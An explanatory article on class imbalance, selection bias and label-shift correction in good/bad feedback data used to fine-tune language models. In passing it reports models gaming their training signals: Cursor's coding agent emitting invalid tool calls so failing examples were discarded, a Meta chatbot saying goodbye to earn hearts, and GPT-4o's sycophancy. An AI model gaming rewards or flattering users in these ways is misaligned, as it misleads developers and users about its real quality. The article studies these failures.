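# Class imbalance and prior mismatch in desirable and undesirable feedback data

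## Good and bad labels on single responses, and what their ratio can mean

After a language model learns to predict text, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of how it should respond. Some of that material is feedback, in which a person or a program marks a single response to a prompt as good or bad. The numbers of good and bad marks are rarely equal. A file with ten bad marks for every good one has a class imbalance, which anyone can find by counting. Prior mismatch is a gap between the share of good marks in the file and the share of the model's responses that really were good. It is harder to find because nobody has recorded the true share. Fine-tuning makes responses like those marked good more likely and responses like those marked bad less likely, so the mix of marks directly affects what the model stops doing.

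Here, a response is *desirable* or *undesirable* according to its label in the training data, and *acceptable* or *unacceptable* according to how a careful rater would judge it. The two can disagree in either direction. For example, a thumbs-up on flattery gives an unacceptable response a desirable label. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among the changes. The company still holds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it adds that votes can favor agreeable responses and likely amplified the problem. The update combined several changes, so the votes are only one possible cause.

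### From a label to a change in the model

Fine-tuning on feedback often works with two copies of the model. Training changes the *policy*, while the *reference model* stays frozen for comparison. Each copy assigns a probability to any response *y* to a prompt *x*, and the log of the ratio between the two probabilities is the *implied reward*:

r(x, y) = β · log [ policy(y | x) / reference(y | x) ]

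Here β is a positive constant, which some methods leave out of the definition. With β at 1, a response that the policy has become twice as likely to give has an implied reward of about 0.69, and one that has become half as likely has about −0.69. If the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, every response starts at zero. The implied reward measures how far training has moved the policy toward or away from a response, so the word "reward" is a little misleading, since nobody assigns it. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, expect it to rise for desirable responses and fall for undesirable ones. Many methods choose a *reference point*, which need not be zero, and count an implied reward above it as a gain and one below it as a loss.

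The standard academic feedback datasets contain pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one the rater preferred. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on these pairs and widens the gap in implied reward between the preferred response and the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single labeled responses and pushes each one up or down from a reference point, along a curve adapted from Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes BCO, which also takes single labels and uses the implied reward as the score of a classifier that tells desirable responses from undesirable ones.

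Single labels are cheaper to collect than pairs, but the good and bad classes may differ in size and in the prompts they cover. Each pair has one winner and one loser for the same prompt, so the classes balance and an easy or popular topic cannot favor one class. However, a pair does not show whether either response was good.

### Where the labels come from

Users' votes are the obvious source of labels, but users rarely vote. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who worked with a coding assistant. The developers voted on roughly 200 of about 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. That figure is an average over all turns. The class ratio depends on the *vote rate*, the probability that a response of a given quality receives a label, which can differ greatly between good and bad responses.

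In the same study, Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of the developers' follow-up messages, and about 7% of turns came out negative and 1% positive. They suggest this is because users have to ask for a better answer when they want one, but often don't need to reply to a good one. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports a smaller imbalance in another set of chat logs, where 13,582 of 148,715 multi-turn conversations contained an expression of dissatisfaction and 5,447 contained one of satisfaction. Neither ratio is an estimate of how many responses were acceptable.

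Other products collect labels without asking for them. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that proposes the programmer's next edit, and the programmer either accepts it with a key press or carries on without it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so labels are plentiful. But a programmer may pass over a sound suggestion because they had something else in mind.

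A developer who has only preference pairs can split them, marking each winner desirable and each loser undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this in most of their experiments and call it a "naive assumption". The split always yields a 1:1 ratio, whether the responses were excellent or useless. To split ratings, a developer needs a cut-off. Jung and colleagues turned a helpfulness score of 5 into a thumbs-up and anything lower into a thumbs-down, so a 4 was classed with a 1. A different cut-off can change the class ratio even when the responses stay the same.

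Programs can also label responses, by running code against tests or comparing an answer with a known solution. If the developer keeps every attempt, the share of desirable labels is the pass rate. This is about as close to true quality as labels get, but it holds only for the prompts in the training set. The pass rate can also be very low. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) lists the rarity of successes early in training among the main obstacles to learning from pass-or-fail rewards alone.

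### Four quantities behind one word

"The ratio" can mean any of four things. Suppose a help assistant gives 10,000 responses, of which 8,000 are acceptable. Users vote on 1% of the acceptable responses and 10% of the unacceptable ones, and we optimistically assume that every vote is correct. The dataset then contains 80 desirable labels and 200 undesirable ones. The developer sets *class weights* of 2.5 for desirable examples and 1 for undesirable ones. These weights multiply each example's loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. The developer also estimates that giving an unacceptable answer is three times as harmful as withholding an acceptable one.

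| Quantity | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Class ratio | Desirable to undesirable labels in the data | 2:5 |
| True share (class prior) | Fraction of the model's responses in use that are acceptable | 80%, or 4:1 |
| Ratio after weighting | Class ratio once the class weights apply | 1:1 |
| Relative cost of errors | Harm of withholding an acceptable answer, against giving an unacceptable one | 1:3 |

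The prior mismatch here is the gap between the 29% of labels that are desirable and the 80% of the model's responses that are good. The file makes the model look bad most of the time, even though every vote is correct.

Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart, called a "Love Reaction", on a response. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages get one. For training, they repeated or favored those examples until hearts made up 10% of a set of one million. Since the 0.1% depends on how often users bother to react and the 10% was an engineering choice, the true share of good responses could be almost anything above 0.1%.

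Weighting the classes and collecting more of one class are different operations, even when they lead to the same ratio. For a file with one desirable label to ten undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that bring the ratio to between 1:1 and 3:2. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a test in which the experimenters removed examples from one class or the other while holding the weighted ratio at 1:1. Removing desirable examples hurt performance much more than removing undesirable ones. So two files with the same weighted ratio can produce rather different models, partly because weighting a few examples more heavily adds no new ones.

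Of the quantities the ratio can express, the harm of a bad response relative to the benefit of a good one depends least on the data. Cursor's published illustration gives Tab a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%. These rewards reflect how much annoyance the company will tolerate for a useful suggestion, and they would be the same whether users accepted 5% of suggestions or 60%. The reward in actual use was more complicated, but Jackson and colleagues say that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

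*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves how to change the proportion of negative examples in a training set so that an ordinary classifier makes the decisions that a given set of error costs calls for. A developer can therefore express costs through a ratio, which is why the two get confused. But a ratio that arose from users' voting habits doesn't necessarily express anyone's costs.

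### Three ways for the data to be wrong

Different faults can produce the same count, so a developer who knows all four numbers still has to ask what caused the counts in the file.

*Label shift* is a change in the class shares that leaves the mix of examples within each class the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with a program that learns to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in a year when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In a later outbreak, far more patients have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray. The help assistant above has only this fault if the vote rate depends only on whether a response is acceptable. If users vote down long bad answers more readily than short bad ones, the mix within the undesirable class also changes, and the label shift assumption fails.

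*Prompt mismatch* means that desirable and undesirable labels come from different kinds of prompt. Jung and colleagues imagine a model that writes well and codes badly, so its thumbs-up labels come mostly from writing requests and its thumbs-down labels mostly from coding requests. Even if every label is correct and the counts are equal, a model can fit such data fairly well by separating code from prose, while learning little about what makes code good.

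*Unlabeled positives* are good examples that get counted as bad because nobody labeled them good. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so a medical record without the diagnosis does not show that the patient is free of the disease. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier from known positives and a set of unlabeled examples that contains both positives and negatives. In feedback data, the main concern is the *contamination rate*, the fraction of responses labeled undesirable that are in fact acceptable. Splitting comparisons into separate good and bad labels raises this rate whenever a good response loses to a better one. The labeled positives are also not always typical of the other positives. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives the example of highly active customers, who leave feedback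 more often than others.

Contamination can also weaken a model's general ability to do the task. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider a model that learns one user's style from that user's past writing, labeled desirable, and other people's writing, labeled undesirable. Both sets of writing draw on the same general knowledge of the task, so training on the raw labels penalizes that knowledge along with the other people's style.

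Meta's heart data has all three faults. The researchers deliberately introduced a label shift by raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10%. There is also a prompt mismatch, because the hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversation with the chatbot. And since every message without a heart counts as a negative, the negatives include nearly all the good responses. Han and colleagues used these labels to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses, and found that it sometimes penalized valid refusals, because people seldom send a heart in response to a refusal. Filtering the data with a safety classifier helped only marginally. A class weight could undo the label shift, but it can't separate the valid refusals from the other negatives, because it multiplies every example in a class by the same amount.

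### What the model learns to avoid

Any change to the ratio therefore raises the question of which responses the model will give less often, and whether it should. Suppose 90% of the help assistant's answers about refunds are acceptable, which is better than its average. A thousand of these answers receive 9 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. If every vote affects training equally, the model learns to avoid these answers unless the votes are weighted, even though most of the answers are acceptable. This is a rough estimate, because in KTO and BCO a vote's effect also depends on the implied reward.

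With the weight of 2.5, desirable labels on refund answers count for 22.5 against 10 for undesirable ones, so training makes these answers more likely. The weight has lowered the *approval threshold*, the share of desirable labels that a kind of response needs before training makes it more likely, from 1/2 to 2/7. But answers about delivery dates, 78% of which are acceptable, get 7.8 thumbs-up and 22 thumbs-down per thousand. After weighting, that is 19.5 against 22, so the model learns to avoid them. By the developer's own standard, an answer is worth giving whenever it has more than a 75% chance of being acceptable, so balancing the classes, a natural default, still suppresses answers the developer wanted to keep.

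Leaving examples out also changes the balance of the data, and it can have stranger effects. Cursor also trains a coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. The agent reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the model learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that the example was discarded and the model avoided the penalty. Cursor then put these examples back in as negatives.

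## Estimating how many responses were really acceptable

Suppose the help assistant's use grows to 100,000 responses, of which 80% are still acceptable. Users now vote up 2% of the 80,000 acceptable responses and vote down 8% of the 20,000 unacceptable ones, and nobody votes the wrong way. That makes 1,600 thumbs-up and 1,600 thumbs-down. The labels are evenly split even though acceptable responses outnumber unacceptable ones four to one, so a developer who looked only at the labels might wrongly conclude that the assistant fails half the time.

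The cause is selection bias: whether a response gets a vote depends on its quality, so the responses with votes are not typical of the rest. Write *q* for the true share, *u* for the vote rate of acceptable responses and *d* for the vote rate of unacceptable ones. Then

q / (1 − q) = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × (d / u)

In the example, the vote-rate ratio *d*/*u* is 8%/2% = 4. Multiplying the 1:1 ratio of votes by 4 gives the correct odds of 4:1, or 80%. But the developer doesn't know the vote-rate ratio, and collecting more votes wouldn't help them find it. A log ten times as long would contain about 16,000 of each label and be just as balanced.

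Very different assistants could have produced the same 3,200 votes:

| True share | Vote rate, acceptable responses | Vote rate, unacceptable responses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 2% | 8% |
| 95% | 1.7% | 32% |

If every vote is correct, at least 1,600 responses were acceptable and at least 1,600 were not, so the true share of acceptable responses could be anything from 1.6% to 98.4%. This matters for training because what the model should learn from the votes depends on the vote rates. If a kind of answer gets equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the rates in the 80% row imply that four in five of those answers are acceptable and the model should keep giving them. With the rates in the 20% row, four in five are unacceptable and the model should learn to avoid them.

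### Rating a random sample

The simplest way to estimate the share of acceptable responses is to draw a random sample from the whole log, including responses nobody voted on, and have careful raters judge each one. If raters accept 320 out of 400, the estimate is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points, and a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many ratings. The size of the log hardly matters, so 400 ratings would give about the same precision for 100 million responses as for 100,000.

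The sample also yields the vote-rate ratio, though less precisely. The balanced votes imply a ratio of 3.2 if the true share is 76% and 5.25 if it is 84%. A margin that is fine for reporting quality therefore leaves a lot of doubt about how strongly to correct the labels. A developer who wants to set weights from the ratio should probably collect more than 400 ratings.

Raters also make mistakes, and a larger sample doesn't correct them. If 80% of responses are really acceptable, but raters wrongly reject 10% of those and wrongly accept 10% of the rest, the measured share approaches 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% as the sample grows. To find those error rates, the developer would need to recheck some of the ratings more carefully.

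A language model can rate far more responses than people can, but its errors may be concentrated where the developer most needs help. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with using a model to filter user feedback. When feedback differs greatly from what the model would predict, the model can't reliably tell whether it is noise or something valuable that the model hasn't learned. A model that rates responses to hard prompts would presumably have the same problem, so people should rate at least part of the sample.

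The larger limitation is that 400 ratings are too few for precise estimates by topic. Spread over 18 topics, they come to about 22 each, with a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points per topic. There are more votes than ratings, so one might instead try to correct the votes with a statistical model.

### Modeling the vote rates

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to recover the true share with no ratings at all. Their system groups prompts by topic and counts the responses, votes and thumbs-up in each group. Within a topic, the model relates these counts to the three unknowns:

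expected votes = responses × [q·u + (1 − q)·d]

expected share of thumbs-up among votes = q·u / [q·u + (1 − q)·d]

Two equations cannot settle three unknowns, which is the same gap that let four different assistants produce one log. Morandi and Viswanathan fill it with priors. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data come in (the class prior is a different thing). Their main priors are

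log u ~ Normal(log 0.07, 0.5)

log(d/u) ~ Normal(log 2.5, 0.6)

The first prior puts the vote rate for acceptable responses at around 7%, most likely between 4% and 11%. Under the second, users are about 2.5 times as likely to vote on an unacceptable response as on an acceptable one, most likely between 1.4 and 4.6 times. The prior on quality itself is weak. The model is hierarchical: the values for each topic come from a shared distribution, so estimates for a topic with few votes also draw on data from the other topics.

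To test this, Morandi and Viswanathan simulated votes on responses whose acceptability was already known. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt from 1 to 10, and counted scores of 7 or more as acceptable. The true share of acceptable responses was 62.5%. The topic-grouping step discarded almost half of the responses because they fitted no clear topic, leaving 10,232 in 18 topics. For each topic, the simulator drew a vote rate for acceptable responses between 2% and 12% and a vote-rate ratio between 1 and 10. About 17% of responses received a vote, far more than in most real products, and every vote was correct.

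| Method | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of thumbs-up among all votes | 26% | none |
| Same, with each topic weighted by its real size | 36% | 33–40% |
| One pair of vote rates for every topic | 85% | 83–86% |
| Separate vote rates per topic, weak priors | 30% | 14–53% |
| Separate vote rates per topic, priors above | 55% | 38–72% |

Only the last interval contains the true 62.5%. When Morandi and Viswanathan varied the largest possible vote-rate ratio from 1 to 30, this method's error stayed between 4 and 13 points, while the error of the plain vote count grew from 2.5 to 43. But when good and bad responses had equal vote rates, the correction made the estimate worse, with an error of 12.5 points, one of its largest, compared with 2.5 for the plain count. In 50 further simulations the interval always contained the true share, but it was typically 40 points wide,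 compared with 8 points for a random sample of 400 ratings.

The priors also match the simulator fairly closely. Its vote rates for acceptable responses average exactly 7%, and the midpoint of its vote-rate ratios, on the log scale it draws from, is about 3.2, not far from 2.5. So the test shows that the method works when the priors are roughly right, but it doesn't show how the operator of a real product would find such priors.

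Morandi and Viswanathan propose estimating the priors from dashboard figures. The operator assumes that about half of the responses are acceptable, doubles the overall thumbs-up rate to get *u*, and uses the number of thumbs-down per thumbs-up as the vote-rate ratio. For the help assistant, this gives a *u* of 3.2% and a ratio of 1, which is the 50% row of the earlier table. The method would give an estimate close to the assumed 50% for any product, whatever the votes, because with this ratio the two fractions in the first formula cancel and the odds are always 1:1.

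The wide priors leave some room for error, but the help assistant's true ratio of 4 is 2.3 standard deviations from the recipe's center. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the recipe tolerates true shares from 30% to 70%, which they consider a wider range than is reasonable for a commercial product, but the deployed system in their opening example has a corrected quality of 83%.

A developer also can't pick the right model by checking how well it predicts votes. The method that was off by 8 points predicted votes only slightly better than the topic-weighted count, which was off by 26. Different combinations of quality and vote rates predict the same votes, so only rated responses or a simulation with known answers can reveal the error. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest using a small rated set as a check, but it would arguably be more useful as an input. A few hundred ratings would supply the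 overall vote-rate ratio, and the model would then use the votes to estimate quality by topic.

### Vote rates in real logs

Borrowing a vote-rate ratio from another product doesn't help a developer much. Morandi and Viswanathan cite industry surveys that put the ratio of negative to positive feedback between 1.5 and 6. Even if that range described the vote-rate ratio itself, the help assistant's true share of acceptable responses could be anywhere from 60% to 86%. Published figures for chatbots are not much more help, because they usually cover only votes and not the quality of the responses that received none.

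The largest published set of votes, analyzed in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is 79.8% thumbs-up. It covers 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude, sampled about evenly by month from October 2024 to November 2025. If users were 2.5 times as likely to vote on an unacceptable response as on an acceptable one, about 91% of responses would have been acceptable. If they were twice as likely to vote on an acceptable one, the share would be about 66%. Sharma and colleagues warn that users choose whether to vote and may vote mainly on notably good or bad conversations.

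The monthly figure rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025. The model may have improved, but the topics also shifted. Over the full period, software development made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations while several more personal topics grew. The users who vote may have changed too.

Some votes are also doubtful judgments of quality. Sharma and colleagues used a classifier to flag conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and found that these had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. Suppose the help assistant's users also vote up 1% of its unacceptable responses, perhaps because the answers flatter them. That adds 200 thumbs-up. Correcting with the ratio of 4 now gives an acceptable share of 82%, which is still close to the true share. But one in nine desirable labels now belongs to an unacceptable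 response, and training on those labels makes flattery more likely.

Follow-up messages are another possible source for this estimate, and they are much more common than votes. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of chat logs. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare models. They labeled 109 conversations message by message for any reaction to the previous answer. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. The LMSYS figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25, but an earlier project had selected those conversations because they contained feedback. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

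That seems inconsistent with the Google developers, who had a negative tone in only about 7% of their turns. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Nam and colleagues looked for negative sentiment, whereas Liu and colleagues also counted rephrased requests, corrections and requests for missing information. Under the broader definition, asking the assistant to label the y-axis of a plot is negative feedback, even if the plot was acceptable. A developer who labeled a response undesirable whenever such a message followed it would train the model to avoid many decent first drafts.

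A lack of follow-up from the user is also ambiguous. About a third of the Google developers' conversations had only one user message, and those users may have got what they wanted or given up.

The labels are noisy even when there is a message to read. Two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 when sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did much worse on whole conversations. It detected 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and of the messages it flagged, 61% actually did. A newer model would presumably do better, but some of the noise comes from the users. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts, and on inspection they saw users praising models for complying with inappropriate requests.

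They also trained two models with KTO on feedback from these logs. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS labels and to 24.3 with the WildChat labels. Mistral-7B's score barely changed with the LMSYS labels but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with the WildChat labels. The experiment did not vary the class ratio, so it can't separate the effect of imbalance from that of wrong labels.

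### When one correction is not enough

In the simulation, vote rates differed between topics. The method that used one pair of rates for every topic treated the resulting differences in votes as differences in quality. It estimated that 85% of responses were acceptable, when the true share was 62.5%, and its interval was narrow despite the error.

For example, suppose half of the help assistant's responses answer account questions and half answer technical ones, and 80% of each group are acceptable. Users upvote 3% of the acceptable account answers and downvote 4% of the unacceptable ones. For technical answers, these rates are 1% and 12%.

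| | Account | Technical | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Thumbs-down | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Estimated share, using a ratio of 4 | 92% | 57% | 80% |
| True share | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The overall ratio of 4 is exactly right for the whole log but far off for each half, where the true ratios are 1.3 for account answers and 12 for technical answers. Training on the raw votes would make the assistant's usual technical answers less likely and its usual account answers more likely, although they are equally good. Counting each thumbs-up four times doesn't fix this, because the weighted ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down is then 12:1 for account answers and 4:3 for technical answers, when both should be 4:1.

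A separate ratio for each topic would fix this case, but vote rates can also depend on the answer itself. Suppose that long and short answers are equally common and equally good, and that users vote down 14% of unacceptable long answers but only 2% of unacceptable short ones. Acceptable answers get a thumbs-up 2% of the time whatever their length. Long answers get 800 thumbs-up and 1,400 thumbs-down, while short ones get 800 and 200. A model trained on these votes learns to avoid long answers. If every topic has the same mix of lengths, correcting by topic won't reveal the problem.

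How often users give Meta's heart reactions depends on more than quality. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often use a heart to close a conversation. They then trained a chatbot partly to earn predicted hearts. In the version that gave hearts the most weight, the proportion of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the bot sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. Hearts rose by 28% while the score from a separate model of helpfulness fell by 16%, so a developer who tracked quality through hearts alone would have seen an improvement.

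Users also differ in how often they vote thumbs-down. If a few hundred frequent complainers cast most of those votes, the vote-rate ratio mainly reflects their habits and will change when they leave. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that, within a topic, acceptability is the only thing about a response or its user that affects voting. They suggest rerunning the estimate with finer and coarser topics, because a noticeable change in the result suggests that the assumption is wrong. But a stable result is only weak evidence that the assumption holds, because finer topics would not separate long answers from short ones or frequent complainers from other users.

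The developer can measure these differences with ratings, but needs many of them. A random sample of 400 responses from the help assistant would contain only about 13 with votes, too few to compare vote rates directly. The developer has to estimate the true share of acceptable responses in each group and combine it with that group's vote counts from the full log. Two topics, two lengths and two kinds of user make eight groups, and a margin of error of 4 points in each takes about 3,200 ratings in total. Estimating the share from a classifier's predictions may take fewer ratings, but the usual methods assume label shift, which does not hold here.

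## Correcting a classifier for a changed share of good responses

Suppose the help assistant's developer trains a classifier on the 1,600 thumbs-up and 1,600 thumbs-down votes to output the probability that a response is acceptable. Half of its training examples were acceptable, so it gives a score of 0.5 to an answer whose features are equally common in acceptable and unacceptable responses. But 80% of the responses in the log are acceptable, so such an answer should score 0.8. If label shift is the only fault in the votes, one formula corrects every score.

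### The correction

Bayes' rule splits the odds that a response *x* is acceptable into two factors:

odds = [P(x | acceptable) / P(x | unacceptable)] × [share acceptable / share unacceptable]

The first factor measures how much more typical the response is of acceptable answers than of unacceptable ones. Under label shift it is the same among the votes as in the whole log, so only the second factor needs replacing. Write *s* for the share of desirable labels in the training data and *q* for the true share. Dividing out the old odds, multiplying by the new ones and taking logs gives

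corrected log-odds = old log-odds + log[q/(1 − q)] − log[s/(1 − s)]

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log[p/(1 − p)]. With *s* at 50% the last term is zero, and with *q* at 80% the middle term is log 4, or 1.39. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.8, 0.2 becomes 0.5, and 0.9 becomes 0.97. The 1.39 is also the log of the vote-rate ratio of 4, so a developer who knows that ratio doesn't need to know the true share as well.

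Usually the developer knows neither. They can estimate the share by rating a random sample of responses, or from the classifier's output on responses nobody voted on. The two standard methods for estimating it from the classifier's output both assume label shift.

### Counting the classifier's predictions

The simpler way is the confusion-matrix method. The developer trains the classifier on some of the votes and tests it on the rest. Say it accepts 90% of the held-out responses with a thumbs-up (the true-positive rate) and 20% of those with a thumbs-down (the false-positive rate). The developer then runs it on the whole log, where it accepts 76% of responses. Those must be 90% of the acceptable responses plus 20% of the others:

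0.76 = 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q), so q = (0.76 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.8

Dividing each class's true share by its training share gives weights of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for desirable examples and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for undesirable ones. Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier with these weights. Epidemiologists used a version of the estimator in 1966 to correct screening tests. Lipton and colleagues added error bounds and showed that it works even with a biased or uncalibrated classifier, as long as the classifier can distinguish the classes.

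The estimate is much more precise when the classifier separates acceptable from unacceptable responses well, because the formula divides every error by the gap between the rates at which it accepts each, here 0.7. If the developer holds out 800 votes of each kind, the estimate of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is smaller than 400 ratings would give. For a weak classifier that accepts 60% of acceptable responses and 50% of unacceptable ones, the gap is only 0.1 and the margin is about 28 points.

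The formula can even give a negative share, as it would if the classifier above accepted only 15% of the log. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, because a negative weight would train the classifier to get those examples wrong. They skip the correction when the classifier barely separates the classes.

### Letting the scores and the share correct each other

Counting predictions throws away the difference between a score of 0.51 and one of 0.99. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, keep it by using expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the true qualities of the responses in the log. The procedure has four steps:

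1. Take the training share, 50%, as the first guess at the true share.
2. Correct every score in the log with the formula above, using the current guess as *q*.
3. Average the corrected scores to get a new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the classifier gives only two scores. Among equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable responses, it accepts 90% of the acceptable ones and 20% of the unacceptable ones. This means 82% of the responses it accepts are acceptable, as are 11% of those it rejects, so its two scores are 0.82 and 0.11. In the log, 76% of responses get the higher score, and the average score across all responses is 0.65. Correcting the scores for a 65% share of acceptable responses raises the average to 0.72. Repeating the correction with each new average gives 0.76, 0.78 and 0.79, eventually converging to 0.80. With only two scores, EM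 reaches the same estimate as the confusion-matrix method, but it can do better when the scores vary more.

Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each class and applied it to test sets with different class shares. When the true share was 80%, EM estimated 77.3% on average and the confusion matrix method 73.9%. When it was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix method 18.1%. Both methods' estimates were too close to the training share of 50%, but EM's errors were smaller. At a true share of 90%, correcting the scores with EM raised the network's accuracy from 88.5% to 91.6%, close to the 92.0% it reached when given the true share.

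They also proposed a likelihood-ratio test of whether the share has changed. It detected a change in all 80 test sets that had one and in none of the ten that didn't. A developer can run such a test before correcting the classifier, but it assumes label shift, as the estimators do.

### Why calibration matters

EM treats the scores as probabilities, so they need to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the held-out responses that score 0.7 should be acceptable. Neural networks' scores are often miscalibrated. Suppose the two-score classifier separates responses exactly as before, but its scores are 0.95 and 0.2 instead of the calibrated 0.82 and 0.11. EM then estimates that 100% of the log is acceptable. The confusion-matrix method still gives 80%, since it uses only the error rates.

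Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, recommend calibrating the classifier before running EM. With two classes, their method reduces to Platt scaling, which replaces each score's log-odds *z* with *az* + *b* and fits *a* and *b* to held-out labels. Temperature scaling, a popular alternative, fits only *a*, so it can make a classifier less confident but can't remove a general lean toward one class. That lean is the worse fault here because a wrong *b* shifts all the log-odds by a constant, just as a wrong share of good responses does.

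Alexandari and colleagues also set the training share to the classifier's average score on held-out data instead of the fraction of desirable labels, so that EM estimates no change when there has been none. In the example, the average score on balanced votes is 0.61, and using it lowers the estimate from 100% to 88%. Platt scaling brings it to 80%. They also proved that the likelihood EM maximizes is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one, a possibility Saerens and colleagues had left open.

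Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, explain why calibrated EM is usually more accurate than the confusion-matrix method. A confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration that replaces all the scores on each side of the cut-off with a single probability, and the lost detail makes the estimate noisier. In their tests on synthetic data and two sets of images, calibrated EM had between a half and a tenth of the squared error. They also split EM's error into a part that shrinks as the unlabeled sample grows and a part due to miscalibration, which doesn't. A developer with millions of unlabeled responses should therefore spend any further effort on calibration.

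A newer method, from *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026), requires less of the classifier, which has to get the likelier class right but not the exact score. The method first counts the classes among the classifier's most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining examples from most to least confident, correcting each score with the class shares counted so far and adding the example's likelier class to the count. It beat EM on the same two image sets, handwritten digits and small photographs. But it assumes that the classifier is accurate and confident about most examples, which is a strong assumption for one that predicts whether users will find an answer acceptable.

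There is little evidence on reward models. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error of 2.76% after Platt scaling for a reward model trained on users' interactions with chatbots, but this is the error in the predicted probability that one response beats another, which is computed from the difference between their scores. A constant error in both scores would distort an estimate of the true share, but it cancels in the difference, so the reported figure does not reflect it.

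### Language models as judges

A developer can ask a language model whether each response is acceptable instead of training a classifier on votes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the judge's pass rate with the same formula as the confusion-matrix method. In their main illustration, the judge accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, so its raw pass rate overstates a model's accuracy if the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it if the true accuracy is higher.

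A common alternative, the difference estimator, can be wrong when the share of good responses changes. It measures the gap between the classifier's acceptance rate and the human one on a labeled set, then applies that gap to the new data. On the help assistant's balanced votes, the classifier accepts 55% of responses when 50% are acceptable, a gap of 5 points. Subtracting 5 points from the 76% in the log gives 71%, but the true share is 80%. The estimate is wrong because the gap changes with the share of good responses, even when the error rates within each class stay the same.

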